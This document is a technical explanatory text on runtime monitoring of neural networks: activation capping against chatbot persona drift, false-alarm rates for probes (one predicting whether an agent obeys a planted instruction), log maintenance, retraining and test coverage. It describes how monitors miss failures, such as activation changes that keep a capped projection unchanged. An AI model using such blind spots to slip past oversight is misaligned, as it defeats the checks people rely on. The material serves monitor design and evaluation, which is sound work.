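Hardware faults tend to produce extreme values in particular places, while a change in a model's behaviour may shift thousands of activations slightly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studies persona drift, in which a chatbot slips from its usual helpful character into harmful or bizarre behaviour. The researchers compared how several openly available models represent different characters, and found a direction in activation space that reflects how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant.

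The position of an activation vector $a$ along such a direction is its projection, $a \cdot v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. With two units and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the vector (5, 5) has a projection of 3 + 4 = 7. The projection is a weighted sum of all the activations, so many small changes can add up. If $v$ has equal weights on 4,096 units, each weight is 1/64, and lowering every activation by 0.5 lowers the projection by 32, although few units would leave their own ranges.

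*The Assistant Axis* reports that deviations along one direction in a model's activation space predict persona drift. Pushing activations towards the assistant end of this direction strengthens helpful and harmless behaviour, and pushing them the other way makes the model more likely to describe itself as something other than an assistant. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes monitoring the projection of activations onto this direction and constraining that projection, which is called activation capping.

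To cap the projection, an engineer needs a limit $\tau$ for normal assistant behaviour, which can come from projections logged during ordinary conversations. If a new projection is below $\tau$, the program moves the vector back along $v$ until it reaches the limit:

$$a' = a + (\tau - a \cdot v)\,v \quad \text{if } a \cdot v < \tau.$$

With $\tau = 8$, the vector (5, 5) becomes (5.6, 5.8). Vectors above the limit stay unchanged, so a low limit doesn't affect most ordinary answers. If $\tau$ is the first percentile of the logged projections, capping changes about one vector in 100 in similar conversations. A higher limit corrects smaller drifts but interferes more often, for instance when a user legitimately asks the model to play a villain.

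Capping clamps activations along one chosen direction instead of clamping every unit. With the same log of 100 million tokens, the expected number of violations per 1,000-token response is 0.00001 for a single lower limit at the logged minimum, compared with 2.6 for ranges on every unit. But the limit misses any change that leaves the projection onto that direction the same. The vector (1000, −740) also has a projection of 8, so capping would accept it. Capping can also miss an arithmetic mistake that a model makes while staying in character.

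The method also depends on knowing what to look for, because the researchers had to decide that character mattered before they could find the direction. *The Assistant Axis* suggests using the projection to measure drift in real time, and describes making capping ready for everyday use as an open challenge.

### Alarms per token, per step or per task

The operator of a monitor has to decide whether an alarm applies to a token, a step or a whole task. A language model agent booking a trip on websites, for example, may take dozens of steps and generate hundreds of tokens in each. If any alarm leads a person to review the whole task, the relevant false-alarm rate is the rate per task.

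*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the false-alarm rate for a whole task can be much higher than the rate per token or step. If each of $n$ tokens or steps has a false-alarm rate of $p$, and false alarms are independent, the rate for the whole task is $1-(1-p)^n$. A rate of 5% per step becomes 40.1% over ten steps and 64.2% over twenty. Without independence, the rate for the task can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). To guarantee a rate of at most 5% for a response of 1,000 tokens, with or without independence, the rate per token would have to be no higher than 0.005%.

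The best unit for a range check, whether token, step or task, depends on what follows an alarm. Clamping takes almost no time and has to happen before the error spreads, so it makes sense to clamp at every token. The step is the natural unit if an alarm blocks an action, and the task is the natural unit if an alarm calls for human review.

To set a limit per task, Gao records the monitor's highest score on each task in a set of normal tasks. With 59 independent tasks, the highest of these scores is a limit that future normal tasks will exceed at most 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. For a 10% rate, 29 tasks are enough. Thousands of tokens from a few tasks cannot replace these independent tasks.

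Gao audited four sets of experiments with this approach. The monitors were probes (small classifiers trained on labelled activations) rather than range checks, but they need an alarm threshold, as a violation count does. In the table, "target" is the false-alarm rate that the threshold was meant to guarantee.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | False alarms / detections, 5% target | False alarms / detections, 10% target |
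|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 94.5% | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| The model will refuse | 93.4% | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction (last token) | 80.3% | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| The same (average over tokens) | 92.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 87.4% | no threshold | no threshold |

The fourth probe has an AUROC of 92.2% but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% target. AUROC covers all thresholds, most of which would cause far too many false alarms. This AUROC also counts each attempt separately, whereas the alarm figures group ten attempts at the same case.

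The third probe's threshold was meant to allow 10% false alarms, but the actual rate was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%. Only 23 independent normal tasks were available for the web agent, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so Gao's procedure set none. There were therefore no false alarms, but Gao does not count this as a success.

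Activations can still be useful. For high-stakes requests, combining the probe with a text-only monitor raised detection at the 5% target from 37.8% to 64.2%. The tests with agents were small, and the one with planted instructions had two fewer positive cases than Gao had required in advance.

Gao also points out that a model calculates its activations from the text and its weights, so the activations contain no additional information about its future behaviour. A sufficiently good monitor of the full text could in principle do as well as any probe, though perhaps with much more computation. This reasoning does not apply to hardware faults, because a flipped bit makes the activations differ from what the text and weights should produce. The activations can therefore reveal a fault before any wrong word appears.

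## Keeping the log current and testing for misses

An operator who runs a monitor for months will want to add new values to its log. New values can widen a minimum-maximum range but never narrow it, so each addition can prevent false alarms but also make the monitor miss failures. Suppose a unit's range is 0 to 10, and the unit outputs 12 on a foggy morning when the network still answers correctly. Logging the 12 prevents the same false alarm on the next foggy morning, but the monitor will then also accept a faulty value of 11.5.

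Henzinger and colleagues treat a false alarm as a sign that the monitor needs more training data, but a false alarm can also come from a hardware fault that leaves the network's answer unchanged. Logging the activation from such a fault can make the monitor miss later anomalies. Suppose a flipped bit raises the unit's activation to $10^{30}$ without changing the answer, and the operator logs that value. The upper limit is now $10^{30}$, which a novel input is unlikely ever to exceed. A flip that turns 0.5 into $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ would still exceed the limit, but one that turns 2 into $3.7 \times 10^{19}$ would not.

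The damage lasts until somebody rebuilds the range from the earlier activations or the inputs that produced them, which an operator who stored only the limits cannot do. A Gaussian range does not protect against a value this large. With 999 ordinary activations and one of $10^{30}$, the mean plus two standard deviations is about $6 \times 10^{28}$. A limit at the 99th percentile of the same 1,000 values hardly moves, because it depends on their order, not the size of the largest.

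### Fixed, cumulative and rolling logs

Logging only inputs that caused no alarm would keep anomalies that caused alarms out of the log, but it would also stop the range from ever widening. These inputs are inside the limits by definition, so a cumulative log, which keeps everything, would give the same limits as a log that nobody updates. In a rolling log, which keeps only recent values, the range could only shrink, because old extremes would drop out and every replacement would lie inside the current limits. The limits can follow a change in conditions only if someone logs values that caused alarms.

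Suppose a reviewer adds such values to the log at the end of each day. A unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10 when logging starts, and the rolling log covers 30 days. In one scenario, a change of season raises every activation by 0.1 a day. In another, a new camera raises them all by 10 overnight. After 100 days, normal activations lie between 10 and 20 in both scenarios.

| Log | Range after the gradual change | Range after the sudden change |
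|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Cumulative | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| Rolling, 30 days | about 7–20 | 10–20 |

With the fixed log, almost every input now causes an alarm. The cumulative log causes few alarms, but it still accepts a value of 3, which a healthy unit no longer produces. The rolling log fits the new conditions best, but it discards the old values, so a season that returns after a year causes false alarms again.

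Now suppose the daily rise of 0.1 comes from dirt building up on the lens, which will eventually make the network misread signs. The numbers are the same as for the change of season, so no rule based on them alone can distinguish the two. With the fixed log, 1% of inputs cause an alarm on the first day, 10% on the tenth and half on the fiftieth. With the rolling log, the share stays at 1%, because each day's values exceed the previous day's limit by at most 0.1. This looks like an ordinary false-alarm rate, and if the reviewer adds the values to the log every evening, the logged range grows to include those caused by the dirt.

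One remedy is to keep both logs and compare their limits. If the rolling log's upper limit has risen 2 above the fixed one, someone should find out why. The comparison can also reveal some failures in which the values never leave their range. When the thermostat on XMM-Newton began switching at temperatures closer together, the limits of a rolling log covering a few days would have moved inwards long before the temperature crossed the alarm limit.

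The monitors of Kurečka and colleagues also use a fixed reference, a model of how an agent moves, and accumulate evidence from small deviations. Which deviations they can detect depends on what they record. In one example, the model gives each move a 65–85% chance of success, but a wind missing from the model raises it to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the agent moves equally often in both directions, 75% of its moves succeed, so a monitor that ignores direction would find nothing unusual, however long it ran.

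### Who reviews the flagged values

Before a flagged value enters the log, someone has to establish whether the network's answer was correct and whether the hardware was working. Checking the answer requires a person who can label the input. To check the hardware, the operator can run the same input again. This second run should use a different machine, because a permanent defect in the first would produce the extreme value again. If the value disappears, it came from a hardware fault and doesn't belong in the log.

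In *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020), a person supplies the correct label after each alarm as part of the monitor's normal operation. If the network was wrong, the program saves the image. Once it has enough images of a new class, it retrains the network to recognise that class and rebuilds the monitor. If the network was right, the program may loosen the monitor, but only once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct.

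To make this loosening gradual, their monitor scores each vector instead of only accepting or rejecting it. It takes each activation's distance from the centre of its cluster, divides it by half the width of the cluster's box, and uses the largest result as the score. The limit starts at 1, which is roughly the edge of the box. After a false alarm with score $d$, the limit $d^*$ becomes

$$d^* + (d - d^*)\,\frac{s^*}{s},$$

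where $s$ is the number of samples collected for the class and $s^*$ is a constant, about 300 for MNIST. With a limit of 1, a score of 1.5 and 600 samples, the new limit is 1.25. This makes the limit less sensitive to a mildly unusual input, but a corrupted value of $10^{30}$ would still ruin it.

Lukina and colleagues trained networks on half of the classes in five datasets and let the other classes appear during use. The monitor could ask for a limited number of labels, in most cases 5% of the dataset's size. On MNIST, 81% of the adjustable monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 60% for boxes that did not adjust between retrainings. The adjustable monitor had the highest precision on four datasets, but on the traffic signs it scored 67% and the boxes scored 70%. The method assumes that someone can supply correct labels in real time, and Lukina and colleagues acknowledge that in medical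 imaging such a person may not exist.

Precision was the only score they could calculate during use, because the person labelled only flagged inputs. Misses cause no alarm, so to find them someone also has to label a random sample of the inputs that weren't flagged. This can take many labels. If 0.4% of those inputs are failures, labelling 1,000 of them turns up about four.

### Why retraining makes old ranges invalid

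Retraining changes the weights that produce the activations, so the logged ranges can become wrong even if every answer stays the same. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the next layer's sums the same. A unit that used to output 0 to 10 now outputs 0 to 20, and normal values above 10 cause false alarms. Halving the incoming weights and bias and doubling the outgoing weights makes the old range twice as wide as it should be. This causes no false alarms, so it may go unnoticed.

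Old ranges stay valid only in layers before every changed weight. For the other layers, the operator has to run the logged inputs through the new network, which is another reason to keep the inputs as well as the limits. Rebuilding can take longer than retraining. Lukina and colleagues needed an average of 26 seconds to retrain their MNIST network and 59 seconds to rebuild its monitor. For CIFAR-10, where they used a slower way of preparing the activations, they needed about 4 minutes to retrain and 41 minutes to rebuild.

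The operator also has to measure the miss rate again. Guérin and colleagues point out that a network with different weights will probably fail on different inputs, so the ideal monitor for it is different too.

### Producing failures for a test

Failures are rare in ordinary use, so testers usually produce them, for instance by withholding whole classes from training or injecting hardware faults. They can also change the conditions, for example by brightening or blurring images, but then they must first check which of the network's answers are wrong, because the absence of an alarm counts as a miss only when the answer is wrong.

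Engineers can also replay past incidents, as Iverson did with data from Columbia's last launch. This is the most realistic test, but there are few incidents to replay. Once engineers have adjusted the limits to catch an incident, replaying it no longer shows how the monitor would handle a new one.

Guérin and colleagues note that choosing unfamiliar inputs for a test always involves subjective decisions. For one benchmark, researchers asked two people to label which images did not belong in ImageNet, and used only those both agreed on. But images that people find difficult are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong.

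### What 300 tests without a miss prove

Suppose a tester produces 300 independent failures of one kind, and the monitor catches all of them. If its true miss rate for these failures were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ tests without a miss show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 tests without a miss. If the monitor misses one of the 300 failures, the upper bound is about 1.6%.

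The tests have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used images of runways seen from landing aircraft. They never put images of the same runway in both the training and the validation data, because such images are too similar. Their 2,212 test images show only 79 runways. If a tester produced one failure from each image and the outcome depended only on the runway, catching every failure would bound the miss rate at 3.7%, not 0.14%.

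The bound also applies only to the kind of failure tested. Suppose all 300 tests used flipped exponent bits, but one failure in ten during use comes from a frozen camera, which the monitor never detects. The monitor then misses at least 10% of failures, and more bit-flip tests would not reveal this.

### Leaving out one kind of failure at a time

Engineers often use known failures to choose the layers, the margin around the limits or the number of violations that triggers an alarm. The closest available test for unseen failures is to leave one known kind out of these choices at a time. With five kinds, the tester makes the choices using four, measures the miss rate on the fifth, and repeats this for each kind. If the miss rates are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 60%, the average is about 15%, but the 60% is a better warning of how often the detector might miss a new kind of failure.

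This test is weak because testers choose the five kinds of failure from those they can think of and know how to produce, and the engineer who designed the monitor has probably thought of the same ones. Since the five aren't drawn at random, testers can't assume that a sixth kind would be exchangeable with them, which would give it a one in six chance of being the hardest to detect. The kinds may also be too alike, since leaving out one type of blur proves little if another type stays in.

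### Boundary coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests exercise, for example by counting the statements that run at least once. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed similar measures for neural networks, using the same logged limits as a range check. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all limits that at least one test input violates:

$$\frac{U + L}{2N}.$$

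Here $N$ is the number of units, $U$ is the number that at least one test pushes above the upper limit, and $L$ is the number that at least one test pushes below the lower limit. If tests on 40 units push six above their upper limits and none below their lower limits, the coverage is 6/80, or 7.5%. Another measure divides each range into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

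A tester can raise boundary coverage just by adding more normal images. Ma and colleagues logged activations on 60,000 MNIST training images and then ran 10,000 normal test images. If all 70,000 are exchangeable, a unit's highest value comes from a test image one time in seven, so the tests should exceed about 14.3% of the upper limits. The observed shares were 13.5% and 14.9% in two of the three networks. The third, which had only 52 units, reached 38.5%, so chance doesn't explain all of its coverage.

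Ma and colleagues also added images altered to mislead the networks. One attack raised the boundary coverage of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, from 4.1% to 11.5%. They took this as evidence that higher coverage could reveal more defects. Another attack, which makes smaller changes, raised VGG-19's coverage only from 2.8% to 2.9%. They concluded that defects occur both inside and outside the logged ranges, and cautioned that higher coverage does not necessarily reveal new defects.

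A more basic problem with using boundary coverage to test a range check is that any test that adds coverage pushes a unit past a limit. A plain monitor on that unit then raises an alarm, so the test can't be a miss. To find misses, a tester needs failures that stay inside the ranges, such as those from inputs that lead to corners of a box where no logged activations fall.

Later studies, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also cast doubt on whether coverage predicts how many faults a test set will find. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no moderate or strong positive correlation between the share of misleading images in a test set and any of five coverage measures. For a sixth measure, tried on 200 sets of 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.54, so sets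 with more misleading images tended to have lower coverage.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults by sorting misclassified images into clusters and treating each cluster as one fault. To check this, the researchers retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on most of the images in one cluster. On average, it got 67% of that cluster's remaining images right, but only 28% of those in other clusters. They also drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes. For this classifier, the rank correlation between boundary coverage and the number of faults found was between −0.01 and 0.15, and never statistically significant. The correlation was higher, at 0.25 to 0.32, for a measure of how much the images differ from one another.

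Coverage may still help find defects that other methods miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that tests designed to raise coverage find fewer defects than gradient-based tests, which calculate the image changes most likely to make the network err. But retraining a network with the gradient-based method did not fix the defects that the coverage tests had found.

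The results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, found that inputs altered to cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs altered with noise. Coverage did reflect how varied a test set was in most of the 33 configurations they tried. A tester can therefore use coverage to notice that the test inputs are too alike, but not to estimate how many failures the tests missed.

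### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared a box monitor with two other monitors on a network that finds the runway in an image. They divide monitors into three categories:

- **Operational design domain (ODD):** the monitor checks whether the operating conditions are those the system was designed for. In this study, it compares the aircraft's position and angles with preset limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side.
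- **Out-of-distribution (OOD):** the monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data, without using the network. In this study, it puts ranges on an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges.
- **Out-of-model-scope (OMS):** the monitor looks for signs of a wrong answer in the network's activations or outputs. In this study, it is a box monitor on the last layer before the output, built only from correct detections.

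Most researchers call box monitors out-of-distribution detectors. Dario and colleagues reserve that term for checks on the input alone, because an unusual activation can come from the input or the network.

An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or detected one that wasn't there. The percentages in the table are out of all 2,212 test images, which are computer-generated.

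| Monitors | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Box (OMS) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD and box | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the wrong answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the categories complement each other, because the combined gains nearly match the sum of the separate ones. But the three monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the wrong answers. Most of the combined gain therefore comes from rejecting more images. The ODD and OOD monitors were each slightly better than chance, while the box monitor rejected 11% of images and caught 20% of the wrong answers. Dario and colleagues think the monitors reject too many correct answers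 for use in safety-critical systems.

In a second experiment, they degraded the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could not detect the degradation because the aircraft's recorded position and angles stayed the same. The table shows the strongest version of each degradation.

| Degradation | Images the network got wrong | Share of these missed by the OOD monitor | Share missed by the box monitor |
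|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 0% | 66% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 0% | 79% |
| Fog | 29% | 4% | 73% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 30% | 80% |
| Noise | 82% | 0% | 94% |

The OOD monitor missed few of the wrong answers here, but in three of the five rows that was because it rejected every image, including those the network got right. It also had an advantage in the brightness test, since brightness is one of the four properties it measures. With weaker frosted blur, it missed more than 80% of the wrong answers.

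Nobody had tuned the box monitor on any of these degradations. Its miss rate was 94% for noise and 66–80% for the other four, so an engineer who had tested it only on those four might have expected far fewer misses on noise. With strong noise, the monitor rejected 46% of the images that the network got right, but only 6% of those it got wrong. It probably missed so many errors because it checks the activations for each runway the network detects. If noise stops the network from detecting any runway, the monitor has no activations to check and raises no alarm.
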